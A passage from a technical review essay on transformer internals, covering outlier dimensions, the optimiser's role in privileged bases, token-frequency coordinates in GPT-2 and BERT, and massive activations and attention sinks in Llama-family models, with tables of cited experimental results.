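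Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination but did not train a model without it, so another cause remained possible. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same prediction error, so the difference in kurtosis isn't simply because the SGD model learned less.

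This result, which Caples and Neuhaus call conclusive, is strong evidence that Adam matters in that model, but larger experiments suggest that Adam is only part of the explanation. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients at random, calculates its step, and rotates the step back. Some of their models also had a modified softmax, which lets an attention head give little attention to every token.

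| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | one scale | 140 |
| SGD with momentum | modified | one scale | 5 |
| Rotated Adam | modified | one scale | 3 |
| Rotated Adam | ordinary | one scale | 323 |
| Rotated Adam | modified | one scale per coordinate | 381 |
| Rotated Adam | modified | LayerNorm | 188 |

Rotating Adam's axes removed the outliers only when the other two changes were also in place. This helps explain why Elhage and colleagues, who were still using Adam, saw no benefit from changing LayerNorm. If either LayerNorm or Adam can produce outliers, changing only one of them won't remove the outliers.

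The ordinary softmax mainly affects the first token of a text. In longer training runs at the same size, rotated Adam with an ordinary softmax reduced the kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. An average over a whole text can therefore mix outliers that occur at most tokens with others that depend on position.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that normalisation and the optimiser interact. Their version of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, was 61 for a 125-million-parameter model with Adam and LayerNorm. It fell to 5 when they switched to SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam in rotated axes, and to 12 when they kept Adam but used a redesigned layer without standard normalisation. With both changes, it was 1.2.

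Scale does not make the outliers inevitable, either. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for models trained to avoid them, compared with about 1,819 for standard models. They replaced the Adam optimiser with Muon and used a single normalisation scale, and they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way on a trillion tokens.

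### How coordinate 275 became special

None of these experiments explains why one particular coordinate stands out. A training run of a GPT-2-scale model, with 768 coordinates, 11 layers and GPT-2's tokenizer, shows how this can happen. After 600 steps, coordinate 275 had large negative values on most tokens. If the final vector were zero except for a negative value at coordinate 275, the model would predict each token at roughly its overall frequency in the training text, regardless of context. The coordinate therefore works as a measure of uncertainty. A neuron that responds to a specific fact can push it toward zero, and one that responds to ambiguous text can make it more negative.

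We can trace this back to one random number. Before training, entry 275 of the embedding for the word "the" with a leading space happened to be −3.72, the most extreme of its 768 entries. This token makes up 3.4% of the training text, so that one entry moved the coordinate's average over the text by −0.12, more than half of its total shift of −0.22.

The first training step changed only the output matrix. Tokens that often follow "the" got a lower weight on coordinate 275, and most other tokens got a higher one. Tokens that follow "the" also tend to be common in general. On the second step, the feed-forward neurons began to push each vector toward the output weights of the token that came next, which for common tokens meant a more negative value at coordinate 275. Each of the 33,792 neurons contributed only slightly, but together they made the coordinate more negative on 98% of tokens. From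 then on, almost any context pushed the output weights of common tokens the same way, and the process reinforced itself.

This is a better explanation of which coordinate stood out than of why a single coordinate did. The starting embeddings are independent draws from a normal distribution, so they have no preferred axes and would look just as random after a rotation. The average embedding points in some direction, but that direction involves all 768 coordinates, and nothing in plain gradient descent would strengthen coordinate 275 alone. Turning a small initial imbalance into a special axis probably requires something that treats coordinates separately, such as Adam. Training from the same starting values with the optimiser working in rotated coordinates would test this.

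Even here, several coordinates are involved. The combination that best reproduces the overall token frequencies puts about half its weight on coordinate 275 and a quarter each on coordinates 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 favours capitalised words without a leading space, which are typical at the start of a document, while coordinate 573 favours pieces from the middle of a word. The difference between coordinates 275 and 573 is therefore related to leading spaces. But it concerns which token will come next, and all three coordinates are active on many kinds of token. Coordinate 138 of GPT-2 small may also be linked to token frequency rather than token class.

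Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text, because the same ones are large whatever the input. Dettmers and colleagues found that removing these coordinates damages the model, but a model can depend on a constant that carries no information about the current token. An outlier coordinate could still carry information about line breaks, but neither its size nor its importance to the model is evidence that it does.

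We could test whether GPT-2 small has a coordinate dedicated to line breaks by comparing its residual stream with many randomly rotated copies. In the original and in each copy, we would choose which of the 768 axes best separates line breaks from other tokens, then score the chosen axes on new text. If the original axis does no better than those from the rotated copies, we have no reason to think the model has such a coordinate.

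## Do single residual coordinates follow how common a token is?

If the comparison with rotated copies found a coordinate in GPT-2 small that is high on commas, full stops and line breaks, that coordinate might follow how common a token is rather than whether it is punctuation. This is plausible because, of all token properties, frequency has the best evidence linking it to single coordinates of the residual stream.

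### Coordinate 138 of GPT-2 small

One such coordinate, 138, can be spotted in GPT-2 small's weights without running the model. Its gain (the learned scale for that coordinate) is unusually large in many of the LayerNorms before feed-forward layers. That made it worth a closer look, but a large gain proves little by itself, because a gain of 4 followed by weights a quarter of the usual size has the same effect as a gain of 1.

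The embedding table is better evidence. It has an entry in coordinate 138 for each of the 50,257 tokens, and this entry tends to be higher for tokens with short embedding vectors. Most coordinates, such as 137, have no such correlation. The entry also tends to be higher for tokens that come early in the vocabulary, which suggests a link with frequency, because byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent pairs first. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's token numbers and their counts in nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. Later tokens are therefore usually rarer, with many exceptions.

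For punctuation, vocabulary order is a poor substitute for frequency. GPT-2's vocabulary starts with the 256 single bytes, so the comma, the tilde and the line break all come before "the", regardless of how common they are. But the trend for coordinate 138 also appears with actual token counts from OpenWebText. The exceptions include fragments of curly quotation marks and the names of dragons from a mobile game, possibly because OpenWebText differs from the text GPT-2 was trained on.

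Coordinate 138 follows frequency in the embedding table, but we can only guess what the model does with it. One suggestion is that GPT-2 starts from a default prediction, in which each token is as likely as it is in the training text, and that coordinate 138 stores this default. To test that, we would have to look at what the attention and feed-forward layers do with the coordinate. Two other candidates for a frequency signal are the length of the embedding vector and the direction along which the embeddings are largest overall, which runs almost exactly through their average. Coordinate 138 contributes a lot to that direction, but the three candidates are not interchangeable.

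We also can't tell from the weights whether coordinate 138 relates to the frequency of the current token or the next one, because GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output. A high value at the start of the stream means that the current token is probably common, while a high value in the final normalised vector raises the scores of common tokens when the model predicts the next one.

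### The coordinates that carry position

Another group of coordinates in GPT-2 small carries position. The first clue again came from the embedding table, where the tokens' entries are spread similarly around zero on most coordinates but cluster around an average far from zero on a few. One guess was that the model uses these few coordinates for position.

We can check this guess by calculating how much each coordinate's entry varies across GPT-2's 1,024 learned position vectors. The coordinates fall into two distinct groups. In one, the entries vary a lot with position, roughly like a sine or triangle wave, and in the other they stay near zero. Most of the odd coordinates from the embedding table are in the first group. The gains in the first layer scale this group down, while later layers change only a few of its coordinates much.

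It is still unclear why the tokens' entries have averages far from zero on coordinates that the position vectors use. A comma early in a text starts with a different value on these coordinates than a comma later on, so these coordinates are poor places to look for a punctuation signal. Coordinate 138 also has an average far from zero, but the position vectors hardly use it.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

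Research on BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, had already shown that a few coordinates can matter far more than the rest. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm that has a gain and a constant for every coordinate. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both numbers were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. The base version of BERT has two, 308 and 381.

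Setting the gain and constant to zero for both coordinates in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million numbers, but it raised the prediction error from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates gave an error of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, the error rose from 1.99 to 7.85. The intact RoBERTa filled the gap in "to critical ___", from a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, with "acclaim", while the damaged one predicted a comma.

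Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values on the outlier coordinates at up to 95% of tokens, so we can't conclude from that comma that the coordinates handle punctuation.

The size of the value still varies from token to token. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) ran BERT on Wikipedia text and compared the size of each outlier coordinate with how common the current token was in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, which is much higher than for random coordinates but means frequency accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

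The link also changes with depth, and differently for each coordinate:

- Coordinate 381 follows frequency most closely in layers 4 to 6, which are also the layers where removing it does the most damage.
- Coordinate 308 follows frequency in the early layers but not in the last ones, and removing it does more damage in the last ones.

Even when a coordinate follows token frequency, that may not be why the model depends on it. Removing the outliers made BERT predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often. Removing coordinate 381 also made it predict more nouns and punctuation. Since punctuation is common, the extra punctuation could be part of the shift toward common tokens.

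Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights to test whether frequency *causes* the outliers. They then removed the coordinate whose loss did the most damage in each model and measured how much accuracy the model lost on a sentence-comparison task.

| Training text | Full accuracy | Without the worst coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
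| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators kept, many common tokens replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making common tokens less common almost removed the effect. This is the best evidence that frequency plays a causal role. But the replacements also garbled the sentences and made the model worse, which could partly explain the result. The experiment also measured damage, and a damaging coordinate need not follow frequency. Puccetti and colleagues leave open whether separators are linked to the outliers because of their special role or just because they are frequent. The same question arises for commas and full stops.

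Puccetti and colleagues also link coordinate 588, RoBERTa's most damaging outlier, to token frequency, but *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traces it to the position vectors. From the fourth position onward, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of those vectors. Both accounts could be right, because a large contribution at nearly every position would explain why the coordinate is large on most tokens, but not why it is larger on common ones.

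GPT-2 also has outliers, and they are more extreme. According to *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), the largest variance of any coordinate is about 3,512 in GPT-2, compared with less than 10 in BERT and two related models. The three coordinates with the highest variance in GPT-2 stayed the same after further training on other tasks. An overview by the AI safety company Conjecture, *basic facts about language model internals*, describes outliers in GPT-2 small that are consistent across layers and tokens. Zeroing them hurts the model's predictions, but the overview does not settle what they are for.

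### Outliers that favour common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of what outlier coordinates do in newer models. They gave eight models the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and had them predict the next token. For each model, they pooled the sizes of all the last-layer coordinates across all the passages and called the top 1% extreme. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median size was extreme, so it had to be extreme on at least half the passages. Dettmers and colleagues instead used a fixed cut-off of 6. Most of the outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found are not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that they have something to do with output.

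The models have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates each, and very few qualified as outliers. Macocco and colleagues set the outliers to zero in one test and all the other coordinates to zero in another.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy: full model | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted: full model | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
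| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
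| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. With only the outliers left, the models repeated a few tokens. Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and OLMo predicted it for 21,532.

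Qwen predicted a lone space most often, 11,967 times, and the comma was third. Llama's five most frequent predictions were "in", the comma, an opening bracket, "and" and a lone space. Someone who tested only whitespace and punctuation could easily conclude that the outlier coordinates encode them, and would miss "in", "and" and "the". But frequency doesn't fully explain the results either, because "the", the most common word in English, is not among Llama's five.

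The outliers favour these tokens through the output matrix. A token's score is a sum over coordinates, so we can split it exactly into two parts:

score(t) = Σ over outliers (cᵢ · uₜᵢ) + Σ over the rest (cᵢ · uₜᵢ)

where cᵢ is the value of coordinate i in the last layer and uₜᵢ is the weight of token t on that coordinate. Common tokens tend to have weights on the outlier coordinates that turn the large values there into a higher score. In Pythia, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the scores of their favourite tokens as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

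Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers raise the scores of common tokens even when those tokens don't fit the context. In passages where Pythia predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when "the" is the right answer. With everything else equal, 5 points make a token about 148 times as likely. Pythia still predicts "States" because the other coordinates together give it an even larger advantage. The outliers therefore work much like a constant added to the scores of common tokens, and the model can predict a rarer word when the other coordinates outweigh it.

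This explanation is fairly convincing for five of the eight models. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, which fits the tiny effect of removing them. Stable LM does depend on its outliers, but removing them makes its predictions less varied. A model can also favour common words without outliers. After 500 training steps, Pythia had only one outlier coordinate, yet it already predicted words like "the" and "and" too often. Outliers became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them did more damage as training went on.

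The BERT results seem to show the opposite, because removing BERT's outliers made it predict common tokens *more* often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and in how an outlier is defined may explain this. The correlations also measure different things, since BERT's coordinates follow the frequency of the current token, whereas those in the newer models favour common tokens as the next token.

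### Is frequency on one coordinate?

No single coordinate seems to carry all the frequency information, even in the output matrix. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) predicted the average probability GPT-2 assigns to each token from that token's row in the matrix. A weighted sum of all the coordinates explained 89% of the variation in the logarithm of this probability, but only a few coordinates correlated strongly with it on their own.

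In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) fitted a single direction to actual token frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. A final vector pointing along that direction makes the model predict each token at close to its overall frequency. The ten largest coordinates account for 15% to 34% of the direction's squared length in Llama and Pythia, and 52% to 86% in Gemma and Qwen, though the largest coordinate in those two accounts for well under half. A single coordinate can therefore follow frequency, but it is usually one of many that contribute to the direction.

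Feed-forward neurons can push the residual stream along a direction that tracks token frequency, and the token frequency neurons found by Stolfo and colleagues seem to do this. In GPT-2 small, however, the entropy neurons, including neuron 584, had a larger effect than the token frequency neurons on how closely the predictions matched overall token frequencies.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues also shows why changing a frequency signal can look like changing a punctuation signal. A small Llama model had to divide cookies among a boy and the four friends he had invited. After "There are 4 friends", it wrote a comma, left out the boy and got the answer wrong. When the researchers scaled the frequency part of the final vector down to 65%, "invited" became more likely than the comma, and the model counted five children. A researcher who counted only commas might mistakenly conclude that the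 change was specific to commas.

### Comparing commas with "the" and "of"

We can tell the two kinds of channel apart by comparing punctuation with equally common words, and by including rare punctuation and rare words.

| Current token | Frequency channel | Punctuation channel |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, full stop | high | high |
| "the", "of" | high | low |
| Tilde, caret | low | high |
| Rare words | low | low |

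Only the middle rows distinguish between the two explanations. They also matter for precision. If commas and "the" were equally common, a coordinate that fired on every comma and every "the" would detect commas with at most 50% precision.

Exact matches in frequency are hard to find, so it helps to fit a formula as well:

value = a + b · log(frequency) + c · P

where P is 1 for punctuation and 0 for other tokens. If c is close to zero, punctuation adds nothing beyond frequency. A clearly positive c would show that the coordinate responds to punctuation as such, but a signature channel would also need values on commas that hardly overlap with its values on "the".

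Token frequencies should be counted with the model's own tokenizer, on text like its training data, and each group should contribute the same number of examples. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models and found that the probes identified frequent words much more accurately than rare ones, so a probe may do well on commas partly because it has seen so many of them.

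"The" and "of" are not perfect matches for a comma because their usual tokens begin with a space and the comma's does not. GPT-2's embeddings form separate clusters for tokens with and without a leading space, so a coordinate that separates commas from "the" might only be responding to the space. The comparison should therefore also include common word pieces without a leading space, such as "ing".

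For coordinate 138, the first version of this test requires only the embedding table and a list of token counts. In later layers, we would need to run the model on ordinary text and sort the positions twice, once by the current token and once by the next. A coordinate that is high just *before* both commas and "the" probably makes the model more likely to predict common tokens, regardless of the coordinate's values on commas.

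## Why do a few coordinates become huge at some full stops and line breaks?

When Llama 2 7B processes the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", four numbers in the middle layers of its residual stream are far larger than all the rest. They are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the tokens "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named such values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The second full stop doesn't have them, although those at the first look like the strongest punctuation signal anyone has found in a single coordinate.

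### Where the spikes occur

The four largest activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B are about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2. They count an activation as massive if it is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In a short text, at most four of about 40,000 activations qualify.

They also ran the model on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The spikes appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30 of 32. Long texts show the same pattern as short ones, with spikes at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If a text has neither, only the first token has spikes.

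Other models also have spikes in a few fixed coordinates, but at different tokens:

- In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has them.
- In Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the first token and the first full stop or line break have them.
- In Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Falcon 40B and Phi-2, they occur at the first token, at delimiters (including commas) and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "of" and "from".

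The spikes in GPT-2 small have nothing to do with punctuation, so that model can't help explain the ones at full stops and line breaks. Even the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 have different patterns. Further training can also change the pattern, as in the version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions, which no longer has the spike at line breaks.

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier dimensions to Llama 2. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations.

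### Removing the spikes and fixing their size

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the spikes do by changing them only in the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model normally.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Spikes set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Spikes set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

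Setting just four of these spikes to zero ruins the model's performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations does no harm. But replacing each spike with its average over 100 texts changes almost nothing. The spikes therefore work like a constant built into the model, which depends on their presence but not on the small differences in their size from text to text.

The test shows that the model doesn't rely on information in the *size* of a spike, but the spike's *location* could still be informative because the test leaves every spike at its own token. To find out, we need to know what causes a token to have a spike.

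### How a feed-forward layer produces a spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by a different Sun with Canziani and others, traces the spikes in Llama 2 7B to the feed-forward layer in layer 2. With Llama's gated neurons, the amount that this layer adds to coordinate k is

yₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x)

where x is the normalised input, gᵢ and uᵢ are the two lists of input weights of neuron i, and Dₖᵢ is its output weight on coordinate k. The argument then goes as follows:

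1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that at spike tokens SiLU changes its inputs very little, so we can drop it: yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x).
2. Every term now multiplies two entries of x by each other. Such a sum is a quadratic form, and we can write it as xᵀSₖx, where Sₖ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the layer's weights.
3. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, its eigenvectors sⱼ, each with a number λⱼ, its eigenvalue. In these terms, xᵀSₖx = Σⱼ λⱼ (sⱼ · x)².
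4. For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others. If we keep only that one, yₖ ≈ λ (s · x)².
5. Normalisation gives x a length of √d, so s · x = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. Therefore yₖ ≈ λ · d · cos²θ.

(The paper prints √d and an unsquared cosine in the last step, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates. The squared projection on s is typically about 1 for an input in a random direction and 4,096 for an input that points exactly along s. A spike of 2,600 would require λ to be at least 0.63. With that value, the layer would add only about 0.6 to the same coordinate for a typical token. The layer therefore greatly amplifies inputs along s and otherwise has little effect on the spike coordinates.

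The same algebra explains why several coordinates spike together. Each spike coordinate has its own matrix, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these matrices share nearly the same main eigenvector s, so an input that points along s makes all of the coordinates large at once. The ratio between two spikes is then the ratio of their matrices' corresponding eigenvalues, regardless of how well the input lines up with s. Of the four values from Llama 2 7B, the first is 1.70 times the second and the third is 1.68 times the fourth. These ratios are close, as we would expect if each pair belongs to one token.

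Coordinates 1415 and 2533 rise and fall together because both respond to the same direction in the layer's input, so neither provides separate information about the token.

### Does one coordinate trigger the spike?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the first step of the derivation, which assumes that SiLU changes nothing. Of the six models they checked, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, only one roughly satisfied this assumption. They also argue that the account underemphasizes the input, where they found something simpler than a direction.

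In Llama 3.2 1B, a single coordinate of the normalised input, number 894, controls the spike. In one of the sequences of five random tokens fed to the model, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had a value of 8.8 on coordinate 894, and none of its other coordinates exceeded 2 in magnitude. At the four later tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

To check that the coordinate causes the spike, they filled the layer's input with random numbers and swapped the largest one into coordinate 894. The output then had a massive activation, but not when they swapped the largest number into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead.

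In their analysis too, when one input coordinate becomes very large, each gated neuron either switches off or contributes in proportion to the square of that coordinate. For coordinate 894, nearly all of the contribution comes from feed-forward neuron 1417, whose output weights are concentrated on the coordinates that spike. The two accounts therefore differ mainly on the gate and on whether the trigger is a general direction or close to a single axis. Both could be right if the direction s lies almost along one axis in some models.

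*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) also found that very few neurons are involved. In Llama 3 8B, setting the input weights of five neurons in layer 2 to zero raised the perplexity on WikiText from 5.75 to 104.57. Zeroing the input weights of all the other neurons in that layer instead raised it only to 10.15.

Coordinate 894 is the closest thing in this literature to a signature channel, but in these examples it marks the first token. The tokens were random, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a full stop in ordinary text would have the same effect.

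### Why the first token and some full stops?

The feed-forward layer can amplify a token only after attention has lined it up with s. An attention layer consists of several heads. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of another set of vectors, the values.

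The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. Its attention output is therefore a fixed matrix multiplied by its own normalised vector, whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this matrix pushes almost any token toward s.

They tested this by putting each vocabulary entry in first position. In Llama 2 7B, all but 113 of the 32,000 entries had a spike there. The share was over 98% in all seven models they tested, although the same tokens rarely had a spike later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. A comma, a full stop and "the" can all spike in first position, so the spike there doesn't depend on the token being punctuation.

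Full stops and line breaks reach the same state in a different way. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned scales of the early normalisation steps, so the scaled vectors are unusually long. As a result, several heads at a full stop attend mostly to the full stop itself, regardless of the text before it. The attention output there is then close to what it would be if the full stop were in first position, and the feed-forward layer amplifies it in the same way.

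This explains why a full stop can have a spike, but not why only the first one does in Llama 2 7B. One possible reason is that a later full stop can also attend to the earlier one, whose key is similar to its own, so it would no longer attend mainly to itself.

Another way to test the role of position is to add a BOS token, a special token that some models place before the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Oh and colleagues put the token in different places in a short example text and checked which tokens had spikes.

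| Model | No BOS token | BOS token first | BOS token after the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | first word, first full stop | BOS token, first full stop | first word, first full stop |
| Llama 2 13B | first word | BOS token | first word |
| Llama 3 8B | first word | BOS token | first word, BOS token |
| Mistral 7B | first full stop | BOS token | first full stop, BOS token |

Mistral 7B gives the clearest evidence that a coordinate with these spikes does not identify full stops. Without a BOS token, the spike is at the first full stop. (Sun, Chen and colleagues had also found spikes at the first token in this model, but Oh and colleagues did not.) When a BOS token opens the text, the same full stop after the same words has no spike.

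In Llama 2 7B, the full stop keeps its spike when a BOS token comes first, so the Mistral result doesn't generalise to every model. Llama 3 8B has no spike at the full stop under any of these conditions.

### What normalisation does to a spike

The spikes make the following layers receive almost the same input for very different tokens, because normalisation divides each vector by its length, and the spikes account for almost all of that length.

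We can see this in the four values from Llama 2 7B, again assuming that each pair belongs to one token. For simplicity, the calculation ignores signs, learned scales and the other coordinates' small contribution to the vector's length.

| | Larger pair | Smaller pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw spikes | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477 |
| Spikes after normalisation | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |
| A coordinate of 0.2 after normalisation | 0.004 | 0.014 |

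One token's spikes are more than three times as large as the other's, but normalisation removes the difference. All the ordinary coordinates, which could distinguish a full stop from "Summer", shrink to nearly zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between spike tokens in Llama 2 7B varied before the spikes appeared and was close to 1 afterwards.

While a spike lasts, later layers receive almost the same input from a first word, a full stop and a line break, so the spike hides which token it is. The residual stream still contains the ordinary coordinates, including any information they hold about the preceding sentence. Near the end of the model, another feed-forward layer cancels the spikes by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign.

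Nearly identical inputs also produce nearly identical keys. An attention head can therefore learn queries that match these keys, so that most of its attention goes to the spike tokens regardless of their meaning. Tokens that draw attention in this way are called attention sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, attention concentrates on the two spike tokens from layer 3 onward. These tokens contribute almost the same vector at every later position, so their effect is similar to adding a constant to the attention layer's output.

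A sink is useful because softmax weights must sum to 1. If nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and a token with a nearly constant value does little harm.

### Coordinate 1415 as a full-stop detector

We can treat coordinate 1415 of Llama 2 7B like any other candidate for a signature channel. Suppose that it fires when its magnitude exceeds 100 and that a 4,096-token text contains 150 full stops.

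| Text | Full stops | Firings | Firings on full stops | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Long text, full stop before any line break | 150 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Long text, line break before any full stop | 150 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the long texts, the coordinate misses at least 149 of 150 full stops. Its F1 score is 0.013 in the second row and zero in the third. The coordinate fires only twice however long the text is, so recall falls as the text gets longer, and a plot of one short sentence is very misleading.

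A broader label such as "full stop or line break" doesn't help, because the coordinate still fires on only one token from that class. A lower threshold would help only if later full stops also differ from other tokens on this coordinate. They might, but that difference would be a weak signal like those in many other coordinates, unrelated to the spikes that drew attention to coordinate 1415.

Coordinate 1415 fits the label "the first token, and the first full stop or line break after it", and could score very well on it. But this isn't a class of tokens in the sense we need, because whether a token belongs to it depends on the rest of the text. In models such as Mixtral, more delimiters have spikes, but so do words like "and" and "of", which would lower precision in detecting delimiters. In long texts most of the spikes are near the beginning, which would lower recall.

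### Do models need the spikes?

Llama 2 7B stops working when the spikes are set to zero, but this only shows that a model trained with them depends on them. Researchers disagree about whether a model could be trained to work without them.

The best evidence that the huge coordinates are a side effect of model design comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

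| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
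| Gate on each head with a fixed learned value | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

With different normalisation, the spikes shrink by a factor of 7 to 40, but the sinks remain and the predictions are at least as good, so sinks don't require spikes. Spikes also seem not to depend on sinks. When the researchers trained a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13% while the largest activation rose to 38,470.

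Gates that depend on the current vector remove most of the sinks and nearly all of the spikes. Such a gate can reduce a head's output when that output wouldn't be useful, so the head no longer has to direct its attention to a sink token. Sun, Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in small GPT-2 models. When they gave each head an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token, the spikes disappeared and most of the attention went to the extra key.

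These results suggest that the heads need a way to contribute little or nothing, and that spikes are just one way to provide it. If so, the spikes serve a real function but are also partly an artefact, because a model can perform the same function without giving a full stop a value of 800.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that the spikes themselves are functional. One theory is that they arise because the residual stream must both hold intermediate results and build up the final answer. To test this, Vemula trained models with a scratch stream that layers can overwrite and a protected stream that they can only add to. The protected stream alone determines the output. If the theory were right, that stream should not need spikes.

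| Model with 290 million parameters | Largest coordinate relative to the median coordinate | Its size at the first token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger pressure to write rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier appeared in the protected stream, in the same coordinate as in the scratch stream, and was larger at the first token than elsewhere. Pressure to write less to that stream concentrated it there more strongly. This is decent evidence against the scratchpad theory, but weaker evidence that models need massive activations. In the standard model, the main outlier was no larger at the first token than at other tokens, so it resembled an outlier dimension more than the spikes in Llama 2. With normalised queries and keys, the concentration at the first token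 disappeared, and the model predicted text about as well as the others. Vemula trained one model per design, at only two sizes, and notes that the spikes in models this small are modest.

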